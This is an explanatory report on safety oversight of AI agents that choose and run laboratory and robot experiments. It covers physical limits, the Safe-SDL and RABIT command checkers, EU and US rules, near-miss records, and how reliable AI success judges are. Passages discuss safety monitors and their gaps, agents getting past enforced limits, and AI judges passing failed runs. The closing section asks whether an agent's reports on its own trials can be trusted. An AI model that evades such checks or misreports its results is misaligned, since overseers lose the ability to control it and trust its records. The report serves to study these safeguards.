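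Laboratories that handle microbes already work this way. American guidance sorts their work into four biosafety levels, according to the microbe and the procedure. At level 1, people can work on an open bench. Level 2 adds ventilated cabinets for procedures that could release infectious droplets, and level 3 adds ventilation that draws air into the laboratory. At level 4, staff wear suits with their own air supply or work through sealed glove cabinets. The precautions are the same however skilled the researcher is. The comparison is weaker for chemistry, because an agent may make a new substance whose proper level nobody knows.

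Pressure vessels are a closer match. The EU's Pressure Equipment Directive requires stricter checks for higher pressures, larger volumes and more dangerous contents. *Safe-SDL* describes relief valves and rupture disks (thin plates that burst at a set pressure), which work even if the control system has failed completely. In the earlier example of a vessel with an 8-bar limit, a rupture disk could release the pressure from the runaway reaction whatever temperature the agent had chosen. The disk has to be large enough to release gas as fast as the reaction produces it, and toxic gas needs somewhere safe to go.

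### Limits that software cannot change

The simplest physical limits make the dangerous action impossible:

- An open water bath cannot get much hotter than 100 °C, while a laboratory hot plate can pass 300 °C.
- A thermal fuse melts at a fixed temperature and cuts the heater's power.
- A dispenser that holds 5 ml cannot pour 50 ml, unless someone refills it.
- A weak motor or a slipping clutch caps the force of a gripper.
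- A switch on the gate of a fenced robot cell stops the arm when someone opens it. The arm restarts only after a person has pressed a reset button outside the fence, whereas ENPIRE's arms restart by themselves after a violation.

Low speed helps because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed. An arm with a moving mass of 5 kg carries 2.5 joules at 1 m/s and only 0.16 joules at 0.25 m/s.

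These limits are most valuable when they do not share a weakness with the agent. Suppose a software limit and a hard-wired stop each fail once in 1,000 dangerous trials. If the failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million trials. If one software failure in ten also disables the stop, both will fail together once in 10,000 trials, a hundred times as often. Uber gave up such a backup when it switched off its test car's factory-fitted emergency braking.

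It is not always obvious which kind of limit a machine has. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that many centrifuges have a lid lock that no outside program can override, while other instruments only raise an alarm, and the controlling software does not respond if its programmer forgot to check for it. *PUDA* (2026), a control system for automated laboratories, falls between the two. An agent can choose from named commands and fill in the values, but it cannot rewrite the code that drives the devices during an experiment.

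Physical safeguards such as walls and fuses do little to prevent harm from materials or data that leave the site. A laboratory that makes an unknown poison in a sealed cabinet still has to control who takes it out.

### One heating command, step by step

*Safe-SDL* combines physical protection with a procedure that every command must pass. It borrows the idea of operating limits from driverless cars, which may be allowed only on certain roads or in certain weather. In a laboratory, the limits become a list of inequalities:

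c₁(x) ≤ 0, c₂(x) ≤ 0, and so on

Here x is the state of the laboratory, including temperatures, pressures and stocks of materials. For the sealed vessel, the list might include temperature − 90 ≤ 0 and pressure − 8 ≤ 0. Suppose the vessel is at 60 °C and 4 bar, and the agent wants to heat it to 80 °C. The procedure has seven steps:

1. **Create.** The agent submits the request, and the software records it with the agent's reasoning.
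2. **Read.** The software locks the heater and vessel so that no other program can use them, and records the current sensor readings.
3. **Undergo.** A digital twin, a simulation that sensor data keep up to date, runs the whole change from 60 to 80 °C. A safe final state can hide a dangerous moment on the way.
4. **Test.** The safety kernel, a small trusted program separate from the agent, compares the simulated run with every operating limit.
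5. **Do.** The heater starts. Sensors track the reaction, and barrier functions correct commands that would break a limit.
6. **Confirm.** If the vessel has reached 80 °C within the permitted error, the software releases the locks.
7. **Abort.** If a check fails, or the readings depart too far from the simulation, the software stops the operation, reverses what it can and logs the failure.

In the agent's earlier measurements, pressure rose by 0.125 bar per degree. A digital twin fitted to those measurements would predict 4 + 20 × 0.125 = 6.5 bar at 80 °C, so the command would pass the safety test. During execution, the runaway reaction at 70 °C would raise the pressure faster than predicted and trigger an abort. But switching off the heater does not stop a reaction that heats itself, and no program can reverse it. Safety would then depend on the cooling and the rupture disk.

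*Safe-SDL* gives an example in which an agent tries to inject a catalyst all at once. The digital twin predicts that the temperature would jump to 300 °C, so the kernel rejects the command. The agent then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. The check works because the digital twin already models the reaction. *Safe-SDL* calls the case documented but does not identify the reaction.

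### What has been tried on real instruments

*Safe-SDL* reports no experiments of its own and leaves deployment results to a later version. It presents the laboratory software UniLabOS as an implementation of its ideas. *UniLabOS* (2025) describes four working installations and a simulated collision check. But *Safe-SDL* uses the abbreviation CRUTD for its seven steps, while *UniLabOS* uses it for "create, read, update, transfer and delete", a way to keep records of materials in line with their real locations. The installations therefore do not test the full procedure.

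In October 2026, some of the same researchers published a more detailed design. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, keep the monitor running while a reaction heats or cools, and block further commands if sensor readings are out of date. The monitor reduces several limits to one number:

margin = the smallest of (T_max − T)/s_T, (F_max − F)/s_F and (d − d_min)/s_d

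T is temperature, F is contact force, d is the robot's distance from glassware, and each s is a fixed scale that makes its term unitless. With a temperature limit of 90 °C, a reading of 80 °C and a scale of 20 degrees, the first term is 0.5. If the force term is 0.6 and the distance term is 0.2, the margin is 0.2, the smallest of the three, and the robot's distance from the glass is the main concern. The system intervenes when the margin falls below a threshold. Operations that cannot be undone carry a label so that the software can require higher approval or refuse to repeat them. Zhang and colleagues had built an initial version of the control software but had not yet finished testing its safety on hardware. They add that chemical, pressure and biological hazards outside the written limits need separate controls and human approval.

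Experiment-as-Code Labs checks each command twice. Before the experiment starts, a program checks for impossible values and steps in the wrong order. Just before each step, it checks the live state of the laboratory. For example, it allows a command to heat to 80 °C only if the heater is free, the temperature is within its safe range and its calibration is still valid. Calibration matters because a heater with a faulty sensor can display 80 °C when the real temperature is different. Yang and colleagues used the system at the University of Michigan to measure how well six salt solutions conduct electricity. The results agreed with earlier work, which shows that the system can run instruments. However, they describe no attempt to give it a dangerous command, so the study does not show that it can stop one.

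Google researchers have tested the simulated run more thoroughly. In *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026) required every block of commands to succeed in a digital twin first. The twin stopped an agent from lowering eight pipette tips, together 72.0 mm across, into a trough 71.2 mm long. But it missed a fault in a dilution series because it tracked volumes and positions without modelling how the dye settled. Each step should have carried over 50 percent of the dye, but the tips sat on the floor of the wells, where dense dye had collected, and carried over about 69 percent. After ten such steps, a liquid would be about 25 times too strong. A person found the cause on video. The error was harmless because the tests used only dye and water.

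The most informative trial of written permissions comes from the University of Toronto. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an agent run an instrument that separates mixtures and identifies the molecules in them. A researcher approved the goal, the method, the sample volume, the number of injections and the wells the agent could use, then switched on its permission to act. The agent made 465 calls to its software tools, and automatic checks refused or delayed 12. One refusal stopped an injection the agent had requested before it had permission. Most of the others prevented duplicate requests or conflicts over the instrument.

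The procedure also had a gap. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher wanted to raise the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the database, outside the approval step. Nothing went wrong, and a person asked for the change, but a limit that someone can edit in a database is weaker than a dispenser that runs out. Liu and colleagues also never used the emergency stop during the campaign, and their checks did not assess whether an experiment was chemically dangerous.

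### The rules for robots in December 2026

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Published; voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Industrial robots and the cells they work in |
| EU Machinery Directive | In force until 20 January 2027 | General machine safety |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Machine safety, including self-changing behaviour |
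| AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | Must apply by 2 August 2028 | AI that performs a safety function |
| EU AI Act, Article 60a | In force, but each country chooses whether to use it | Real-world tests of machines with high-risk AI |

ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, treats safety as a property of the whole application, since an arm that is safe with a sponge may be unsafe with a knife. The 2025 edition added limits on contact with people and requirements for cybersecurity. The standard relies on assessing the risks of a defined task, which is difficult when an agent keeps inventing new tasks. Humanoids pose another problem because cutting the power can make them fall on someone. In 2025, ISO began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively.

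The EU Machinery Regulation has specific rules for machines that change their own behaviour. Manufacturers must consider how they intend the behaviour to evolve, as far as they can foresee when they sell the machine. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and record safety-related decisions, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. A Northern Ireland Assembly paper confirms that the regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so these rules were not yet binding in early December 2026.

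The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery out of the main high-risk regime of the AI Act. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

The same law narrowed the definition of a safety component. It now covers an AI system only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes systems intended solely for automation or better performance. An AI model that monitors a robot for danger may therefore face stricter rules than the agent that creates the danger by choosing the robot's trials.

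Article 60a lets each EU country set up its own scheme for tests outside the laboratory. A company must agree a testing plan with the authorities, obtain informed consent from participants and have qualified people oversee the test. A test can last six months and be extended once by up to six more, and the company is liable for damage under existing law. For other kinds of high-risk AI, testers must also ensure that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The list for machinery omits this condition, perhaps because physical harm such as a burn cannot be reversed.

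### Laboratories and their remote customers

Employers have duties whether a person or a program designs the experiment. The American laboratory standard requires them to write a chemical safety plan that states which operations need prior approval. Under the EU's Chemical Agents Directive, new work with hazardous chemicals may begin only after someone has assessed the risk and put precautions in place. Neither rule was written for an agent that fills a 384-well plate with new mixtures. Nobody could assess each well separately, so in practice the laboratory has to assess the whole range of ingredients, volumes and temperatures that the agent's operating limits permit.

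Remote laboratories run experiments for customers who may never visit. *Safe-SDL* reports that Emerald Cloud Lab, an American company, verifies users' identities and compares commands with authorized experiments. These checks confirm that the right account sent the order, but they may reveal little about what the customer plans to do with the product. A dangerous customer could also order one harmless-looking step from each of several laboratories.

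Existing screening rules mostly concern sellers of synthetic DNA. Under a 2024 American framework, federally funded buyers were to use suppliers that screen both sequences and customers, but a presidential order in May 2025 called for the framework's revision. British screening guidance from 2024 is voluntary. Separate laws restrict dangerous pathogens, toxins and drugs, but a laboratory that runs a customer's procedure can create a hazard from unrestricted ingredients. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) concludes that current biosecurity policy does not address the risks of combining capable models with remotely accessible laboratories. Regulation is harder still because the customer, the AI model and the robot may be in three different countries. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) therefore calls for international coordination and for every institution that uses such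 a system to be able to suspend it immediately.

Some exploration escapes most of these rules. EU machinery law exempts machines built specially for research and used temporarily in a laboratory. The AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and its provisions on real-world testing do not cover tests inside a laboratory. A university team that builds its own robot and lets an agent experiment with it may therefore be subject only to workplace law and ordinary liability. The United States has no federal workplace standard specifically for robots, though employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognized serious hazards. That duty does not cover a robot that explores in a private home unless someone works there.

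### Who is responsible when an AI chooses the experiment

An AI agent cannot pay damages or lose a licence, so responsibility stays with people and organizations. *Safe-SDL* makes scientists responsible for the purpose of the research, safety engineers and compliance officers for the operating limits, and equipment makers and installers for the hardware that enforces those limits. This division can be hard to apply in practice, because the scientist may never have seen the experiment that caused the harm.

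At Toronto, the agent once worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, who had approved the limits but not each injection. The people who set the limits have the most to explain if an accident happens within them, but whoever built and maintained the enforcement comes under scrutiny if the agent gets past them. A laboratory can prepare for both cases by recording who approved each limit and who changed it.

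Changes to software can also shift legal responsibility. Under the Machinery Regulation, a company that substantially modifies a machine, physically or digitally, takes on the duties of its manufacturer. If a coding agent rewrites a robot's control program in a way that creates a new hazard and calls for new guards, the laboratory that ran the agent could take on those duties. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and takes account of a product's ability to keep learning.

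### California's permits and the suspension of Cruise

California has the best-known system for expanding a machine's permissions in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one and offering them for public use. The California Public Utilities Commission regulates paid rides. Companies must carry insurance, report collisions and describe where and when their cars can operate.

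Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, moved through these stages over several years:

| Date | Permission |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | Testing without a safety driver |
| September 2021 | Public use in parts of San Francisco, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at up to 30 mph |
| June 2022 | Paid rides under similar limits |
| 10 August 2023 | Paid rides throughout the city at any hour |
| 18 August 2023 | Fleet halved at the DMV's request, after a crash with a fire engine |
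| 24 October 2023 | No driverless operation; testing with a safety driver still allowed |

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over was meant to be the safe response. An abort procedure in a laboratory could fail in the same way, for example if it cut the power to a stirrer while a reaction was producing heat.

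The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise initially showed officials video that ended before the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown the full video. Cruise admitted in a 2024 settlement with federal prosecutors that it had given a federal regulator a false report about the crash.

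The case shows that a regulator can withdraw permission quickly, and can move a company back a stage instead of ending its work. But the suspension came 22 days after the crash, partly because the DMV depended on the company for evidence. Regulators who license robot fleets would need direct access to recordings.

It is also hard to collect enough evidence before each stage. By the rule of three, five million miles without a death would show only that the death rate was below 60 per 100 million miles, while the American average is about 1.3. *Safe-SDL* proposes similar stages for laboratories, based on six levels of autonomy. A system would typically move up a level after hundreds of operations without an incident and drop back automatically after an accident or a broken limit. But after 300 operations without an accident, the accident rate could still be as high as 1 percent. That rate may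 be acceptable for dye spills but not for explosions, so the physical limits would have to stay in place after the system moved up.

### Cost, speed and narrow data

Containment adds little to the cost of each trial when a robot runs many of them. If a fence, interlocks and a hard-wired stop cost $20,000, and the arm completes 850 trials a day, as the AutoEval arm did, the equipment adds about six cents per trial over a year. A laboratory for dangerous microbes costs far more, and small research groups could lose access to some kinds of work.

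Licences can also be slow, and even a month's wait would be useless to an agent that changes its plan every hour. Supporters reply that the authority should license a range of materials, speeds and temperatures and let the agent choose within it, as the Toronto researchers did. That removes most of the delay, but someone then has to judge the whole range before knowing which experiments the agent will pick.

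Tight limits don't always slow learning. Liu and colleagues replayed their data to an agent with different budgets. When the budget covered all 28 injections, the agent worked through the plate in order and reached the best mixture on the 21st injection. With smaller budgets, it typically reached that mixture around the seventh. They ran the largest budget only once, so the result suggests but doesn't establish that scarcity can make an agent choose more carefully.

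The most serious objection is that contained sites produce narrow data. Robots already train on too few kinds of settings, and a fenced cell has no children, pets or crowded markets. Small chemical samples have a similar weakness, since a reaction that stays cool in a vial may overheat in a tank. Operators can add some variety by rearranging furniture, changing the lighting and using dummies in place of people. To get the rest of the variety, supporters of containment rely on widening the limits in stages.

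However, each stage produces evidence mainly about the conditions it allows. Cruise's night driving at 30 mph revealed little about daytime traffic, and a robot that has practised only with cold water has no record of handling hot water. Whoever approves the next stage has to judge what new dangers it will bring before they have appeared in any trial.

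## Can the dangers be listed before the trials begin?

Mathematical limits and licences protect mainly against dangers that someone has named. The safety test in *Safe-SDL*, for example, covers only dangers that have an inequality on its list. People who want a supervisor at every trial expect the list to have gaps. Maffettone, Friederich and colleagues (2023) agree in *What is missing in autonomous discovery* that nobody can anticipate every complication, and add that a laboratory without regular human supervision loses a layer of checking. Badly cleaned equipment, for instance, might contaminate a safe procedure and create something harmful with nobody there to notice.

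Engineers can also list what is allowed and forbid everything else. Ginkgo's staff did this when they let GPT-5 combine only ingredients they had stocked. But someone still has to judge whether the permitted items are safe, alone and in combination, and may overlook the same dangers as someone listing what to forbid.

### Rules for one laboratory

The best test of such a list comes from the Hein Lab, an automated chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia. A robot arm there carries vials between a powder dispenser, a syringe pump, a centrifuge, a shaker and a hotplate. Students and researchers control the equipment with short Python programs.

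The powder dispenser's glass door has broken more than once because a programmer forgot the command to open it. Similarly, if the program omits the command to collect a finished vial from the dispenser, the arm will push the next vial into it. A limit built into one device cannot prevent either accident. The hotplate can reject a temperature above its threshold, but the arm's controller has no information about the door.

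Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (2024), describe a program that checks every command against a list of rules. They gathered the rules from three sources:

- Logs of the commands that the laboratory's computer had sent over three months. The logs showed, for example, that a door always opened before the arm went in.
- The laboratory's researchers, who were most concerned about collisions and an overheated hotplate. Where their advice conflicted with a pattern in the logs, the team followed the advice.
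- Checks that programmers had already written into their experiments, such as a 10 mg limit on powder.

This produced 11 rules for laboratories in general and four for the Hein Lab. One of the four allows only containers with stoppers into the centrifuge.

RABIT applies the rules in four steps:

1. It reads the state of every device, such as whether a door is open.
2. It checks whether the next command is allowed in that state. The arm may enter the dispenser only if the door is open.
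3. If the command moves the arm, a simulator checks the whole path for collisions. Without the simulator, RABIT checks only the destination.
4. It predicts the state that the command should produce, lets the command run and reads the devices again. If a door should now be open but is still closed, RABIT assumes a malfunction.

If any check fails, RABIT stops the experiment and alerts the user. The laboratory asked for this, but Wattoo and colleagues warn that stopping can be dangerous too, for example if someone bumps into an arm that is holding a volatile substance.

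The checks add about 0.03 seconds per command without the simulator and about two seconds with it, mostly because of the simulator's graphical display. The two-second delay more than doubles the time a command takes, so the team plans to bypass the display in everyday use.

### What the rules missed

The researchers tested RABIT on two inexpensive robot arms surrounded by toys and cardboard models of the equipment, and ran some tests in the simulator. They first deliberately broke every rule on the list, and RABIT detected every violation. They then asked a colleague to introduce mistakes into the programs as an inexperienced user might, and RABIT initially detected only eight of the 16.

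The difference between those results matters more than either score, because breaking each rule in turn tests only the dangers that the people who wrote the list thought of, while the colleague was free to create others. But 16 mistakes by one person are a small sample, so the true detection rate for mistakes of this kind could be anywhere from about 25 to 75 percent. Wattoo and colleagues caution against treating their figures as a forecast for real laboratories.

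RABIT caught every mistake involving the dispenser's door, including an attempt to close it on the arm, but it missed a collision between the two arms. One arm was waiting above a rack of vials when the program sent the other to a point nearby. The arms came from different manufacturers, and each measured positions in its own coordinate system, so RABIT could not calculate how close they were. When the team tried to convert both sets of coordinates to a single system, the calculated positions were wrong by an average of 3 cm. A 3 cm safety margin would not have been enough, because some errors must have been larger than the average.

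The team found two ways to avoid measuring the exact distance between the arms. The arms can take turns, with the moving arm treating the parked one as a fixed box to avoid. Or each arm can stay on its own side of an invisible wall, so that both can move at once. Both rules limit how the arms can work together. Once engineers know that a danger exists, they can therefore prevent it with a rule even if they cannot measure it accurately.

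Other failures had different causes:

- **An incomplete model.** The colleague slightly lowered the position at which an arm picked up and put down vials. RABIT had calculated collisions for an empty gripper, so a vial in the gripper hit the platform and broke.
- **A missing sensor.** When an arm failed to pick up a vial, the experiment continued without one. The rules covered whether an arm was holding something, but the gripper had no pressure sensor to confirm it.
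- **A command with no effect.** One arm ignored an instruction to move to an impossible position and went straight to the next one. If the skipped position was part of a detour around an obstacle, the arm could hit the obstacle.

After the team revised RABIT, it detected 12 of the 16 mistakes, including all six that could have broken expensive equipment. The simulator caught one more, which raised the rate to 81 percent. But the team had used these mistakes to improve the program, so that rate does not show how well RABIT would detect new ones. RABIT never raised a false alarm in the tests, which gives users less reason to switch it off.

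The list can also contain errors. A Hein Lab researcher spent about three hours entering the details of the equipment, and the team spent another four correcting them. One coordinate, for example, had a minus sign where it needed a plus. RABIT also has no rule that accounts for people nearby. Staff at a second laboratory in the same university told the team they had stopped using safety sensors because of false alarms and malfunctions.

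### The missing record of accidents

A team that wants to list dangers would normally start with past accidents, but there appears to be no public register of accidents and near misses in self-driving laboratories. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, observe that papers in the field have not focused on safety, and that scientific papers in general seldom discuss laboratory safety. Wattoo and colleagues could find no earlier figures to compare with their own. The shortage of published accidents is therefore not evidence that accidents are rare.

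*Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) calls for safeguards against everything from near misses to catastrophic failures, and compares these laboratories with other autonomous machines such as cars. Companies that test self-driving cars in California have to report collisions, but self-driving laboratories have no equivalent requirement.

The command logs behind RABIT provide a rare count of crashes. In *Arming IDS Researchers with a Robotic Arm Dataset* (2022), Gujarati, Wattoo and colleagues described 25 runs they had supervised at the Hein Lab. Three (12 percent) ended with a robot arm crashing into another device, but with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent. A person moved the arm with a joystick in 12 of the runs, so the figure does not describe fully automated work.

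The count also leaves out some possible near misses. The team labelled the other 22 runs benign, including some that an operator had stopped, for instance after putting the wrong vials beside the arm. That label suited a project on detecting cyberattacks, but for a safety record, a stopped run may be as informative as a crash.

Two accidents outside self-driving laboratories are better documented. Neither involved an AI agent choosing experiments, so they are useful only as comparisons.

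### A comparison: the Ocado warehouse fire

In 2021, three robots collided and caught fire at the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Erith, near London. ExtremeTech's *Robot Collision Sets London Warehouse Ablaze, Delays Orders* (2021) reports that the robots, each about the size of a washing machine, could pass within 5 mm of one another on a large grid. More than 800 people had to leave the building, but nobody was hurt. About 100 firefighters and 15 fire engines attended, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

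Ocado had already lost a warehouse in Andover to fire in 2019. Robotics 24/7, a trade publication, attributes that fire to an electrical fault in a battery charger and a plastic lid on a robot. Safer chargers and lids would have addressed the known cause but would not have prevented a collision two years later.

Ocado had also improved its general fire protection after 2019. The company credits these measures with limiting the damage at Erith to less than 1 percent of the grid, though the firefighters presumably helped too. Measures that slow a fire can work whether it starts in a charger or a collision, so designers have to expect a fire but do not have to list every way it could start.

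### A comparison: the Texas Tech explosion

On 7 January 2010, a chemical exploded in front of a graduate student at Texas Tech University. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* (2011) describes the project, which made and tested potentially explosive new compounds so that security services could learn to detect them.

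The two professors in charge had set a limit of 100 mg per batch, but only verbally. None of the students investigators interviewed knew of a strict limit. The injured student and a colleague had been making batches of 50 to 300 mg of a nickel compound. They needed more for a full set of tests and worried that separate batches might differ, so they decided to make about 10 g at once, a hundred times the limit. They did not consult the professors, and no written rule required them to.

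The students knew that small amounts did not explode on impact when wet with water or hexane, a solvent, and assumed the same would be true of a larger amount. The senior student put about half of the batch into a mortar, added hexane and gently broke up the lumps. He took off his goggles and walked away. When he came back and stirred the mixture once more without putting them back on, it exploded.

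An exploring agent, too, could choose to run a single large batch because it would give more consistent data. It could also wrongly assume that a pattern in small trials will continue in a larger one, as in the earlier example of the runaway reaction.

A detailed list of dangers can still omit a whole category, as Texas Tech's did. Its chemical safety plan called for hazard assessments and prior approval of some procedures, but these requirements covered poisons and other health hazards, not explosions. The university had modelled the plan on a federal standard with the same emphasis.

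*The price of a lab accident* (Buntz, 2026) reports two earlier warnings, both near misses in the same research group. In one, someone mistakenly scaled a batch up to 30 g, and the student who was later injured saw it happen. The university had not formally documented either near miss.

The case gives little reason to expect that a person at the bench will recognize an unfamiliar danger. The student had years of laboratory experience, had read about similar compounds and had witnessed a near miss. Requiring the professors' approval might have prevented the accident, because they had set the limit. Stocking too little of the ingredients for a 10 g batch might also have prevented it, and would not have required anyone to understand how the wet compound behaved in bulk.

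### Learning from near misses

UC Santa Barbara's *Close Call/Near Miss Reporting* defines a near miss as an incident that could have become an accident, and its examples include equipment failures and unexpected reactions. Reports of near misses can add a danger to the list before it injures anyone. After the explosion at Texas Tech, the Chemical Safety Board recommended that the university start collecting them, and it later recorded that the university had set up an online system in 2014 (Chemical Safety Board, 2015). Also in 2014, the US National Research Council recommended that organizations let people report near misses without punishment, according to the university association APLU.

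The Analytical Scientist, a trade magazine, describes an unexpected reaction that produced triacetone triperoxide, a powerful explosive. Emergency services destroyed it in a controlled explosion and nobody was hurt. The magazine calls for a free, searchable database of such incidents, because organizations often keep the details to themselves and other laboratories cannot learn from them.

Automated laboratories could record near misses more easily than ordinary laboratories, because software can log every blocked command and sudden stop without anyone filling in a form. But software can log only what a rule or sensor detects. In the Hein Lab tests, a run with a missing vial would have looked normal in the log.

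A good record can also help a laboratory estimate how incomplete its list is. Suppose it has recorded 40 near misses of 15 types, and ten of those types have occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, gives the probability that the next near miss will be of a new type:

types seen exactly once ÷ total near misses = 10 ÷ 40 = 25 percent

If only two types had occurred just once, the estimate would be 5 percent. The estimate depends on this count because, when many types have appeared only once, there are probably many others that have not appeared yet. The estimate assumes that the laboratory keeps doing the same kind of work. If an agent moves on to unfamiliar materials, the probability of a new type may be much higher.

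### Four kinds of danger

How well a danger can be listed depends on what someone has to know to recognize it.

Some dangers involve a single device, such as a hotplate that overheats. The manufacturer usually knows the safe limit and can build it into the device.

Other dangers arise between devices. An arm and a glass door may each be working normally when they collide. These dangers are harder to list, but their number is manageable. The six machines on the Hein Lab's bench form 15 pairs, and a seventh machine would add six more. Engineers can examine each pair, although they may miss dangers that involve three machines or an object that a machine is carrying.

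In other cases, a normal action is dangerous because of the situation. If a tube is open, the same centrifuge command may only make a mess with water but could spray a toxic or infectious sample into the air. The Hein Lab's rule about stoppers covers this example only if the software has correct information about the stopper. A complete list would need a rule for every such detail, and the coding agents tested by Sun and Zhang often missed dangerous details in a scene.

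Finally, some dangers are unknown to science. Chemists cannot look up whether a compound explodes if nobody has made it before. They can sometimes infer the risk from similar compounds, as the Texas Tech professors did when they set their limit, but they cannot write a rule for an effect that nobody suspects.

| Danger | Simulation | Mathematical limits | Human supervisors | AI monitors | Containment |
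|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One device exceeds its limit | Shows it if the model includes the limit | Prevent it | Often too slow | Seldom needed | A fuse or small dispenser can prevent it |
| Devices interfere with one another | Shows it if one model includes them all | Prevent it if positions and states are accurate | May notice if they are watching | May notice on camera | Reduces the harm |
| The situation makes a normal action dangerous | Often leaves out the crucial detail | Need a rule and a sensor for that detail | Often notice if they know the materials | Sometimes notice | Reduces the harm |
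| Nobody knows the danger exists | Cannot predict it | Have no rule for it | May notice warning signs | May notice warning signs | Reduces the harm if the site is strong enough |

Human supervisors are therefore most useful for dangers that depend on the situation. They have less advantage over the agent when the danger is unknown to science, because they don't know about it either. They can still stop a trial after a warning sign, such as an unexpected colour or smell, but some reactions happen without warning or too fast for anyone to respond.

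### Why a search for novelty finds unlisted dangers

Bayesian optimization is the most widely used way for self-driving laboratories to choose experiments, according to Maffettone and colleagues. One common version gives each possible experiment a score:

score = expected result + k × uncertainty

The number k sets how much uncertainty adds to a mixture's score. Suppose the goal is a high yield and k = 2. A familiar mixture has an expected yield of 70 percent with an uncertainty of 2 points, so it scores 74. An unfamiliar mixture has an expected yield of 55 percent, but its uncertainty is 15 points, so it scores 85 and the agent tries it first. If the yield turns out to be 55 percent and the uncertainty falls to 3 points, the mixture's score drops to 61. The agent then tries the mixture with the highest score, which may be another unfamiliar one.

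The uncertainty is high because few people have tried similar mixtures, which also means that few have had a chance to discover the dangers. The agent can therefore reach the mixtures for which the list of dangers is least complete, even if it isn't seeking danger.

An algorithm such as SafeOpt can treat uncertainty about pressure as a reason for caution and uncertainty about yield as a reason to explore. This protects against high pressure, because someone has named that danger and installed a sensor, but not against a poisonous by-product that nobody expected and no instrument measures.

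Rules that prevent accidents from listed dangers also increase the share of accidents that come from unlisted ones. Suppose that 10,000 trials would cause 20 accidents from listed dangers and one from an unlisted danger. Rules that prevent 95 percent of the listed accidents leave one of each. The laboratory is much safer, but half of its remaining accidents come from dangers that are not on the list. That share is likely to grow if the agent spends more of its trials on unfamiliar mixtures.

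Most new experiments are probably harmless. Tobias and Wahab describe a robot from 2018 that explored how pairs of chemicals react and discovered four new reactions. Nothing in their account suggests that these reactions were dangerous, but a list of known reactions made beforehand could not have included them.

A laboratory can make the search easier to check by limiting the ingredients. Thirty ingredients form 435 pairs, which chemists could compare with published tables of incompatible chemicals. They also form 4,060 groups of three and more than a billion combinations in total. Nobody can assess each one, even before considering different amounts and temperatures.

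Keeping each trial small is the most dependable protection against combinations that nobody has assessed. Tobias and Wahab note that self-driving laboratories typically handle small quantities, which limits most chemical accidents. Small quantities offer much less protection against microbes, because a few that escape can multiply.

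## Can an agent's report of its own trials be trusted?

Someone who oversees a large robot fleet can watch very few of the trials and knows about the rest only from a log, a score and perhaps a summary written by the agent. All five views of oversight rely on such records. For example, supporters of simulation use them to choose policies, and regulators use them to decide when to widen a licence.

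Teams that run robots unattended, such as ENPIRE's, accept that they must rely on the agent's reports. The opposing position is that nobody should rely on a result that the agent alone produced, judged and wrote up. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* argues that science suits AI partly because nature does not try to deceive the experimenter, but overseers of a large fleet seldom observe nature directly. They depend on a success judge and an agent, and either can be wrong.

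### How often AI judges are wrong

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether 13 vision-language models could tell from recordings if a robot's attempt had succeeded, using 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. It scored them on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognizes, on which random guessing would score 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, or roughly one wrong verdict in four.

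The models did well when an object's movement revealed the outcome and badly when the outcome depended on contact. On assembly tasks, none scored above 0.60, perhaps because only a few dozen pixels show whether a peg is fully in its hole. Cropping the video to the decisive area raised the best model's average by 2.3 points but helped little with assembly. The tests did not include GPT-6 Astra or other leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

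All five models trained to detect robot failures also scored below the general models they were built from. One of them, RoboFAC, had a published accuracy of 80.6 percent, but about 80 percent of the attempts in that test were failures. In a balanced sample of the same data, it labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) reports that its specialist judge raised robots' success rates in simulation and in the real world. That judge scored 0.85 and 0.74 on the two FailBench collections from its own developers, but averaged 0.60 on the others. A judge's score on its developers' data is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform on another robot.

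Mistaking a failed run for a success is the error that matters most for safety, and several judges tend to make it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a judge that passed 61 of 101 failed runs. Navasardyan and colleagues saw the same tendency when they informally read one model's reasoning. RoboFAC shows that not all judges have this tendency.

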